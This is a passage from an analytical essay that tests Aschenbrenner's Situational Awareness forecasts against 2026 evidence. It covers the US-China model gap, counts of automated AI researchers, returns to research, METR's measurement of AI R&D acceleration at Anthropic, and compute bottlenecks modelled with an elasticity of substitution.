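The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, found a longer lag. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models and level with GPT-5.

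CAISI (2026) used a statistical method from school testing, in which models are the students and test problems are the exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each problem j a difficulty δ_j. The probability that the model solves the problem is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted the models' abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given problem were more than 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

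The size of the difference depended heavily on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 7 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
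| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

DeepSeek's own results showed V4 performing about as well as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so the disagreement between them seems to come mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, which makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's. CAISI's estimate of the gap is larger than the four-month average for open models, probably because the hardest tests for V4 had so much influence on it.

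### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After the release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

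That was too generous. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%. Kimi K3 did take first place in a test where people choose which of two models built the better web interface, with a rating of 1,679, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618.

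Kimi K3 was also well behind in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

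In another test, the models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in 20 on average. These results are preliminary and cover only one field, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Still, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity a month earlier.

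In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall and probably six. This is a personal judgement, but it fits the mixed results better than the claim of parity or the cybersecurity results alone. If this estimate and CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 are both right, Kimi K3 narrowed the gap.

### Why 3% and nine months can both be right

Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, found the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Earlier editions compared ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. If the new figure is also based on Arena ratings, the gap would be about 40 points at a rating of 1,500, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

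The rating gap measures how much better people find one model's answers than another's, and most people do not ask questions that only the best model can handle. Expressing the gap as a percentage is also slightly odd, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing how often each model wins.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial company's research arm, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence pointed to two Chinese models near the top of LiveBench, a public ranking covering several kinds of task. The percentages are therefore probably differences in benchmark scores, and the fall of a third in one month may reflect a single strong release, Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

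In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". The figure cannot come from Stanford's series, which had already reached 2.7% in April. It looks like a later figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, but China Daily's summary gives no source, so the method may have changed between June and October.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. Because the nine-month figure is a forecast, it does not contradict a 3% gap in October or show that the lag had already grown.

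Some evidence supported the warning. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) had reported the day before that Zhipu (Z.ai) was late with its next large model, GLM-5.5. An anonymous source partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation and said the new restrictions on computing power could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computing power. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) also described Chinese labs as catching up to their American rivals but at risk of slowing down.

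Longer intervals between releases would greatly increase the average lag. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model that is four months behind, and American models keep improving steadily. Just before the lab's next release, its best model will be ten months behind if the interval is six months, and 16 months behind if the interval is a year. The average lag rises from seven months to ten, even though the lab is no further behind on release days.

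Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading labs, while China has a changing group of dozens of strong ones. Because other Chinese labs can release models between one lab's releases, the national lag is usually shorter than any single Chinese lab's, unless chip restrictions delay all of them at once.

| Date | What the estimate compares | Chinese gap | Source |
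|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Capabilities Index, up to the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | Capabilities Index, best Chinese model | About 8 months | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index, best open-weight models | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| April 2026 | Stanford's comparison of the top models | 2.7% | Caixin Global |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
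| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison | 9% | ChinaTechNews |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison | 6% | ChinaTechNews |
| July 2026 | Overall judgement of Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | thezvi |
| October 2026 | Top models, method unclear | About 3% | China Daily |
| November 2026 | Forecast under tighter restrictions | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |

The percentages fell in 2026, but the estimates in months show no clear trend. The most reasonable estimate for that year is a lag of four to eight months. At Aschenbrenner's rate of one OOM of effective compute a year, that lag is 0.3 to 0.7 OOMs, so the best American models had the equivalent of about two to five times as much effective compute as the best Chinese models.

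### What biases the measurements

Developers can train a model for the kinds of problem that appear in well-known tests, so that its scores overstate how well it works in practice. They can also choose which results to publish. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Those results suggest a much smaller gap than the FrontierMath or cybersecurity results do.

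American labs also publish exaggerated scores. SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 scores published by developers with independent results and found that the developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. Exaggeration therefore should not distort the gap much, as long as both sides' results come from their developers. The choice of measure matters more than exaggeration, since SPAR Research also found that the size of the gap varied nearly fivefold with the measure used.

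Private tests reduce the problem because a developer cannot train for questions it has not seen. They are a likely reason CAISI finds a longer lag than DeepSeek's results imply. But outsiders cannot check whether the private questions are fair or happen to suit one country's models. CAISI is also part of a government that is trying to stay ahead of China. Publishing its method and committing to its tests in advance limits how far that could influence the result.

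Test scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses during the test. Thezvi notes that all of Kimi K3's published scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used far more tokens than similar tests of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models with the same score may therefore perform considerably differently with the same amount of computing power.

Distillation makes the gap harder to interpret. A model that learned from Claude's answers does have the abilities it learned, although thezvi suspects that distillation makes Kimi K3 look better on benchmarks than in practical use. But the model's score is a poor guide to how fast China would progress without American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, talent and data,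 and those that depend on the United States through distillation, smuggling or espionage, because they want to know what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down. If Chinese labs depend heavily on American models, they would probably catch up more slowly during a slowdown than if they made progress independently, and they might find it hard to overtake American labs.

Most of these biases make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are, and so does counting only released models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. In December 2025, China still had no model better than o3, so it was eight months behind counting from the release and twelve months behind counting from the announcement. But OpenAI may have improved o3 between the two dates.

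Chinese labs also have unreleased models, so the bias in the measured gap comes from the difference between the two countries' release delays. This bias is likely to grow if American labs keep their strongest models for their own research or hold them back for security reasons. That matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because an intelligence explosion would start with the best model inside a lab, and public tests might not show how far ahead that model was.

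### Gaps among American labs

The three leading American labs are closer to each other than China is to the best of them. In December 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. First and third were about 4 points apart, or three and a half months of progress, and all three uncertainty ranges overlapped. The highest Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

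By July 2026 the order had changed, at least in building web interfaces. Claude Fable 5 was 13 rating points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so people would prefer its work only about 52% of the time. In CAISI's April tests, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.6 by a larger margin, 261 points. But Opus 4.6 was already about two months old, and a new release can reverse the order.

A six-month national lead doesn't give any one American lab six months to spare, because its closest rival is usually another American lab, which may be only a few weeks or months behind.

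### Years ahead, and the future of open models

Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and considered a lead of about two years healthy. The longest lag Epoch AI found was 14 months, and by 2026 even the estimates that put China further behind were well under a year. Correcting for unreleased models might add several months, but probably not enough to bring the lead to two years.

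This does not quite refute Aschenbrenner's forecast, because the labs did not keep all their secrets and Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale. But his argument also requires the lead to exist by the time AI automates AI research, which he expects around 2027 or 2028, so a six-month American lead would have to quadruple in a year or two.

His expectation that open models would struggle has been less accurate. Edwards and Emberson found that the lag of open models had grown only slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In July, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted two open models, both Chinese, among those scoring at least 50, an unofficial threshold for leading models, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. They were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The best open model from outside China, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38, so the forecast has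 been more accurate for American open models than for open models in general.

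## From 100 million automated researchers to ten years of progress in one

A lead of a few months could become far more valuable if AI took over AI research and progress sped up as much as Situational Awareness predicts. Aschenbrenner forecasts 100 million automated researchers and a decade of progress in one year, and he gives most of the arithmetic in footnotes and optional sections.

### Counting the researchers

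Aschenbrenner estimates the number of automated researchers by working out how much text a lab's chips could generate in 2027, then dividing by the amount of text a person's thinking would fill in the same time.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chips, in A100-equivalents | Tens of millions, for example 30 million |
| Cost of running each chip | $1 an hour |
| Tokens per dollar, at GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 price | 33,000 |
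| Tokens the chips generate | About 1 trillion an hour |
| Tokens in an hour of human thought | 6,000 (100 a minute) |
| Human-equivalents | About 165 million, which he rounds to 200 million |
| After reserving half the chips for experiments | About 100 million |

The automated researchers would each work all 168 hours of the week, about as many as four people with full-time jobs.

In this calculation, Aschenbrenner assumes that an automated researcher costs no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. Larger models cost more to run, and by the usual scaling rule a training run 100 times bigger needs a model about ten times bigger. He expects better algorithms to offset this extra cost, as they had before. In 2024, GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release.

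The figures from 2026 are mixed. Colossus 2, the largest data centre, has the equivalent of about 3.7 million A100s, so a lab would need several sites of that size to reach 30 million. But tokens have become much cheaper. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, partly because of competition between sellers.

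It is much harder to say how many tokens an AI needs for an hour's worth of research. An AI that tries several approaches and checks its own work could easily need ten times Aschenbrenner's figure. The table varies his assumptions, using factors of ten where there is no good measurement.

| Case | Chips | Share running researchers | Tokens per dollar | Tokens per hour of work | Human-equivalents |
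|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens ten times cheaper | 30 million | 50% | 330,000 | 6,000 | 830 million |
| Aschenbrenner's assumptions | 30 million | 50% | 33,000 | 6,000 | 83 million |
| Only Colossus 2 | 3.7 million | 50% | 33,000 | 6,000 | 10 million |
| Also ten times more tokens per hour of work | 3.7 million | 50% | 33,000 | 60,000 | 1 million |
| Also a smaller share of the chips | 3.7 million | 10% | 33,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
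| Also tokens ten times more expensive | 3.7 million | 10% | 3,300 | 60,000 | 20,000 |

The highest figure is about 40,000 times the lowest, but even 20,000 would be far more than the few hundred researchers Aschenbrenner counted at a leading lab in 2024.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from a much smaller workforce in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They assume that a lab can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase. A lab with 1,000 researchers would then have the equivalent of 900,000.

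### Trading copies for speed

A few very fast researchers can be more useful than many slow ones, because some steps in research have to wait for others. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a lab can replace k³ copies of a model with a single copy that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, it trades 125 copies for one that runs 25 times faster. Total thinking falls by a factor of five, but each line of thought finishes much sooner.

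He supposes that the copies already think at five times human speed. The trade would bring them to 125 times, which he rounds to 100, and he concludes that a lab could run about 1 million of them. That seems about six times too many. If the lab's capacity equals 100 million people thinking at normal speed, it can run only 20 million copies at five times that speed. Dividing by 125 leaves 160,000 fast copies. Each would still do a year of human thinking in about three days.

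Large training runs would still take months by default. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lab could do only a handful during the intelligence explosion, or use one of its five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to shorten them, cutting a three-month run to nine days. He finds fewer runs "kind of scary", because each new model might be far more capable than the one before.

### Why a million times the effort gives ten times the speed

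Aschenbrenner rounds the increase in research effort to a factor of a million, but expects progress to become only about ten times faster. Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and they would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. The tenfold figure is his judgement of the speedup after allowing for both problems, and he calls it conservative.

A simple way to express the losses is to treat research speed as proportional to effort raised to some power p. If a million times the effort gives ten times the speed, p is 1/6, because 1,000,000^(1/6) = 10. Davidson and Houlden expect an initial speedup of 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8. An 8-fold speedup from 900 times the effort implies that p is about 0.3, and with that exponent a million times the effort would make research almost 70 times faster.

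Aschenbrenner therefore assumes many more researchers than Davidson and Houlden, but much less benefit from each, so his speedup depends fairly little on the headcount. Starting from 300 human researchers and using p = 1/6, 10 million human-equivalents would make research almost six times faster, and 1 million would make it about four times faster. With only 20,000, research would be about twice as fast, which would not produce a decade of progress in a year unless the speedup grew later.

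### Returns to research

Whether the speedup grows depends on how quickly research becomes harder. Economists measure this by the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If r is 2, doubling the total amount of research ever done makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many automated researchers. The next fourfold gain requires twice as much new research, but the larger workforce finishes it in less time, so progress can keep accelerating on its own. If r is below 1, the research needed for each gain grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows down.

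Aschenbrenner estimates r from recent history. At 0.5 OOM a year, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years. He thinks a leading lab's research staff grew perhaps tenfold over four years, from tens of people to hundreds. Since 100 is 10 squared, r is about 2. Strictly, he should have used cumulative effort instead of headcount, but the two grow at the same rate if headcount has grown steadily for long enough.

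The estimate leaves out the growth in computing power. Training compute also grew about 100-fold in four years on his trend. If computing power for experiments grew just as fast and mattered as much as staff, the combined input would have grown by √(10 × 100), or about 32-fold, and chips would account for part of the progress he credits to researchers. With a fixed supply of chips, r would then be only about 0.67.

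He also counts the staff of one lab, although every lab benefits from research done elsewhere. And r depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers still dispute. With the same tenfold growth in staff, Patel and Han's 1.57-fold gain a year would give an r of 0.8, while Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year would give 4.

Davidson and Houlden adjust for limited computing power, and also for the possibility that better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and think progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate after the initial speedup. In their model, each doubling of efficiency takes

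2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to Aschenbrenner's scenario. Progress starts at ten times the trend, so the first doubling takes 22 days, and p is 0.3.

| Returns to research (r) | Time to gain 5 OOMs |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 29 years |
| 0.67 | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 9 months |
| 2 | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 5 months |

A low r delays the result much more than a high r brings it forward. But even an r of 0.67 would allow about 3 OOMs in the first year, which is six years of algorithmic progress at the trend rate. An r of 0.4 would allow almost 2 OOMs. This supports Aschenbrenner's fallback argument that the sudden increase in research effort would produce a large jump even if the process could not sustain itself.

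He is also right to reject the idea that automated researchers would only keep progress at its present pace. He thinks a lab might need thousands of human researchers to maintain that pace for another four years, and it would be a strange coincidence if automation supplied exactly that much effort.

The evidence for a particular value of r is still poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates rely on weak data and badly specified models. It finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and proposes experiments to improve it. One reader of the post would rather study what keeps AI from doing the actual work, such as its need for large amounts of data or limited ability to learn on the job.

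### How much more efficient algorithms can become

Returns must eventually fall, because no algorithm can train a model with almost no computing. Aschenbrenner notes that another 25 orders of magnitude of efficiency would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than ten calculations, which is impossible. But he needs only five, and he argues that current methods are crude enough to allow that much improvement. For example, Meta's Llama 3 used as much computing to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a hard question. Humans also learn from a tiny fraction of the data that language models need.

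Davidson and Houlden try to quantify the comparison with human learning. They suppose that developers train the first fully automated researcher with 10^28 calculations. Training could then become about 4 OOMs more efficient before it matched human learning. Better data and learning methods might allow further gains, so they place the limit on efficiency 6 to 16 OOMs away. They admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

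Progress would slow well before reaching the limit. In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit, and progress accelerates only while r is above 1. If the limit is 10 OOMs away and r starts at 2, r falls to 1 after 5 OOMs, so progress could accelerate throughout Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. If r starts at 1.2, acceleration ends after only 1.7 OOMs.

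They ran many simulations with different values for the initial speedup, r and the distance to the limit. They found about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would. The chances of the same progress fitting into four months or less were 40% and 10%.

These results are closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than they look, because Davidson and Houlden count a year of progress differently. Their year includes growth in computing power and adds one OOM of effective compute. Aschenbrenner's decade of purely algorithmic progress adds five OOMs, so it equals five of their years. The probability they give his main forecast must therefore lie between 20% and 60%.

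The simulations make the cautious assumption that computing power stays constant. But they also assume that nobody slows the research to understand it or make it safe, so the simulated progress is faster than it would be under Aschenbrenner's own recommendations.

### The last tenth of the job

Everything so far assumes that AI can do the whole job. If people still have to do part of it, that part limits the speedup. Suppose AI can do 90% of a lab's research work instantly. The human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, so the lab finishes ten projects in the time it used to need for one. Adding more AIs won't make the lab any faster until they can do some of the remaining work.

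If AI does a share a of the work and does it s times faster, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI automates 90% of the work and does it 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 9.2 times. Automating 70% would give a speedup of at most 3.3 times, even with infinitely fast AI. In computing, this calculation is called Amdahl's law, and economists make a similar argument about growth. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, so a lab could do somewhat better by choosing projects that need less human work.

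Aschenbrenner accepts the argument and expects the last 10% to be unusually hard to automate. He thinks this would delay full automation by a couple of years, and gives the following stages for that case. The last column shows the smallest share of the work that AI would have to do under the formula, even if it worked instantly.

| Period | What AI can do | Pace of progress | Minimum share automated |
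|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most engineering, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5–2 times faster | 33–50% |
| 2027/28 | More than 90% of research | At least 3 times faster | 67% |
| 2028/29 | All of it | At least 10 times faster | 90% |

Aschenbrenner's estimate for 2027/28 is modest, since automating 90% of the work could in principle allow a tenfold speedup. He expects labs to have trouble coordinating so many automated researchers. He adds that by the time AI can do the hardest part of the job, it will already be far better than humans at the easier parts.

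### The speedup at Anthropic

The best evidence on actual speedups is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

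The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because the earlier figures understated Anthropic's progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

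Faster progress can have causes other than AI doing research. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

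Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Anthropic had been slightly more cautious in August, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of its indicators.

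The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 = 1.74.

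An overall speedup of 1.7 times falls within the 1.5- to 2-fold range Aschenbrenner predicted for 2026/27. Algorithmic progress alone may have accelerated more. If half of normal progress comes from computing power, and AI has not sped up that half, the other half must be running at 2.4 times its normal pace to give 1.7 overall. Anthropic would then be between his first two stages. But this is one lab, and the measurement mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

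### Long tasks and judgement

METR also measures the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete, using how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours, on new tasks with checkable answers, by November 2026.

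At that rate, the time horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours around August 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours around September 2028. These dates fit Aschenbrenner's schedule, but they come from extrapolating the trend well beyond the tasks METR has tested.

The trend is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, a horizon could change by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour horizon could really be about 12 hours or 62.

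Equal multiples are also not always equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

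AI still does worse on research tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

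Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* raises the same concern, that progress may not have sped up since the first reasoning models on tasks without easily checked answers. If judgement is the last tenth of the job to be automated, AI could become extraordinarily good at coding while making research only a few times faster.

### When forecasters expect full automation

Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

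| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if progress sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
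| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic. Their earlier model also predicted the latest observation badly. Even its most aggressive version, less than three months old, gave under a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. METR's estimate may be too high, or the model may have been wrong. If the model was wrong, adjusting it to fit the new figure does not make it much more trustworthy.

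Their forecasts have moved earlier throughout the year. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). An automated coder is so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's forecasts shortened only slightly in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The large change came after METR's assessment.

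The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Lifland and colleagues do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation may be a broader milestone than automating AI research, so the difference between the two forecasts could be smaller than it appears.

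In a 2025 article cited by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett were also sceptical that an intelligence explosion based on software alone would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. By Aschenbrenner's count, that would be two years of progress instead of ten.

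## Experiment compute as a limit on faster research

A lab that replaced its staff with 100 million automated researchers would still have the same chips for testing their ideas. The researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Aschenbrenner expects a million times the research effort to make progress only ten times faster, in large part because of this limit.

### Labour and experiments in one formula

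Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution. K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour from people or AI, and F is the resulting research effort:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. Compute and researchers are good substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back research output.

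Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, and labour then grows a million-fold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and research effort rises to

(0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √1,000,000)² ≈ 250,000

If σ is 0, the inputs are strict complements, like cars and drivers. F then equals the smaller of K and L, so it stays at 1 and the extra researchers achieve nothing. The table gives some values in between.

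| σ | Research effort with a million times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000× | Unlimited |
| 1 | 1,000× | Unlimited |
| 0.83 | 24× | 32× |
| 0.77 | 10× | 10× |
| 0.7 | 5× | 5× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup corresponds to a σ of about 0.77, if the two inputs have equal weight and researchers don't duplicate each other's work. He is therefore already assuming a fairly severe bottleneck. But at that value, tenfold is also close to the maximum speedup, so adding more researchers would hardly help.

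According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. These values would limit the speedup to between 2-fold and 100-fold. Forethought thinks the value for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Most economic studies observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. Firms also reorganise over time to use whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might do this in days or weeks.

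### Estimates from four AI labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They collected each lab's headcount, average pay, training compute and the price of renting its chips, which gave them 27 observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs used much more of it per researcher. The size of this shift implied a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute.

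They then accounted for the growing size of frontier models. Because a test at close to full scale takes more computing power every year, they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean the two inputs are strict complements.

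The results are opposite because a unit of computing became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to researchers' pay. Over the same period, researchers' share of spending fell. If labs spend a growing share of their money on something as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it to replace something else, but if it is getting more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

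If σ is above 1, a software-only intelligence explosion is possible when the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1 and the supply of compute is fixed, an explosion would require discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a constant human workforce, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This especially weakens the version with near-frontier experiments, because it holds the number of experiments constant, leaving only differences in headcount to explain once the analysis controls for training compute. The estimate of 2.58 also fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices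 differently.

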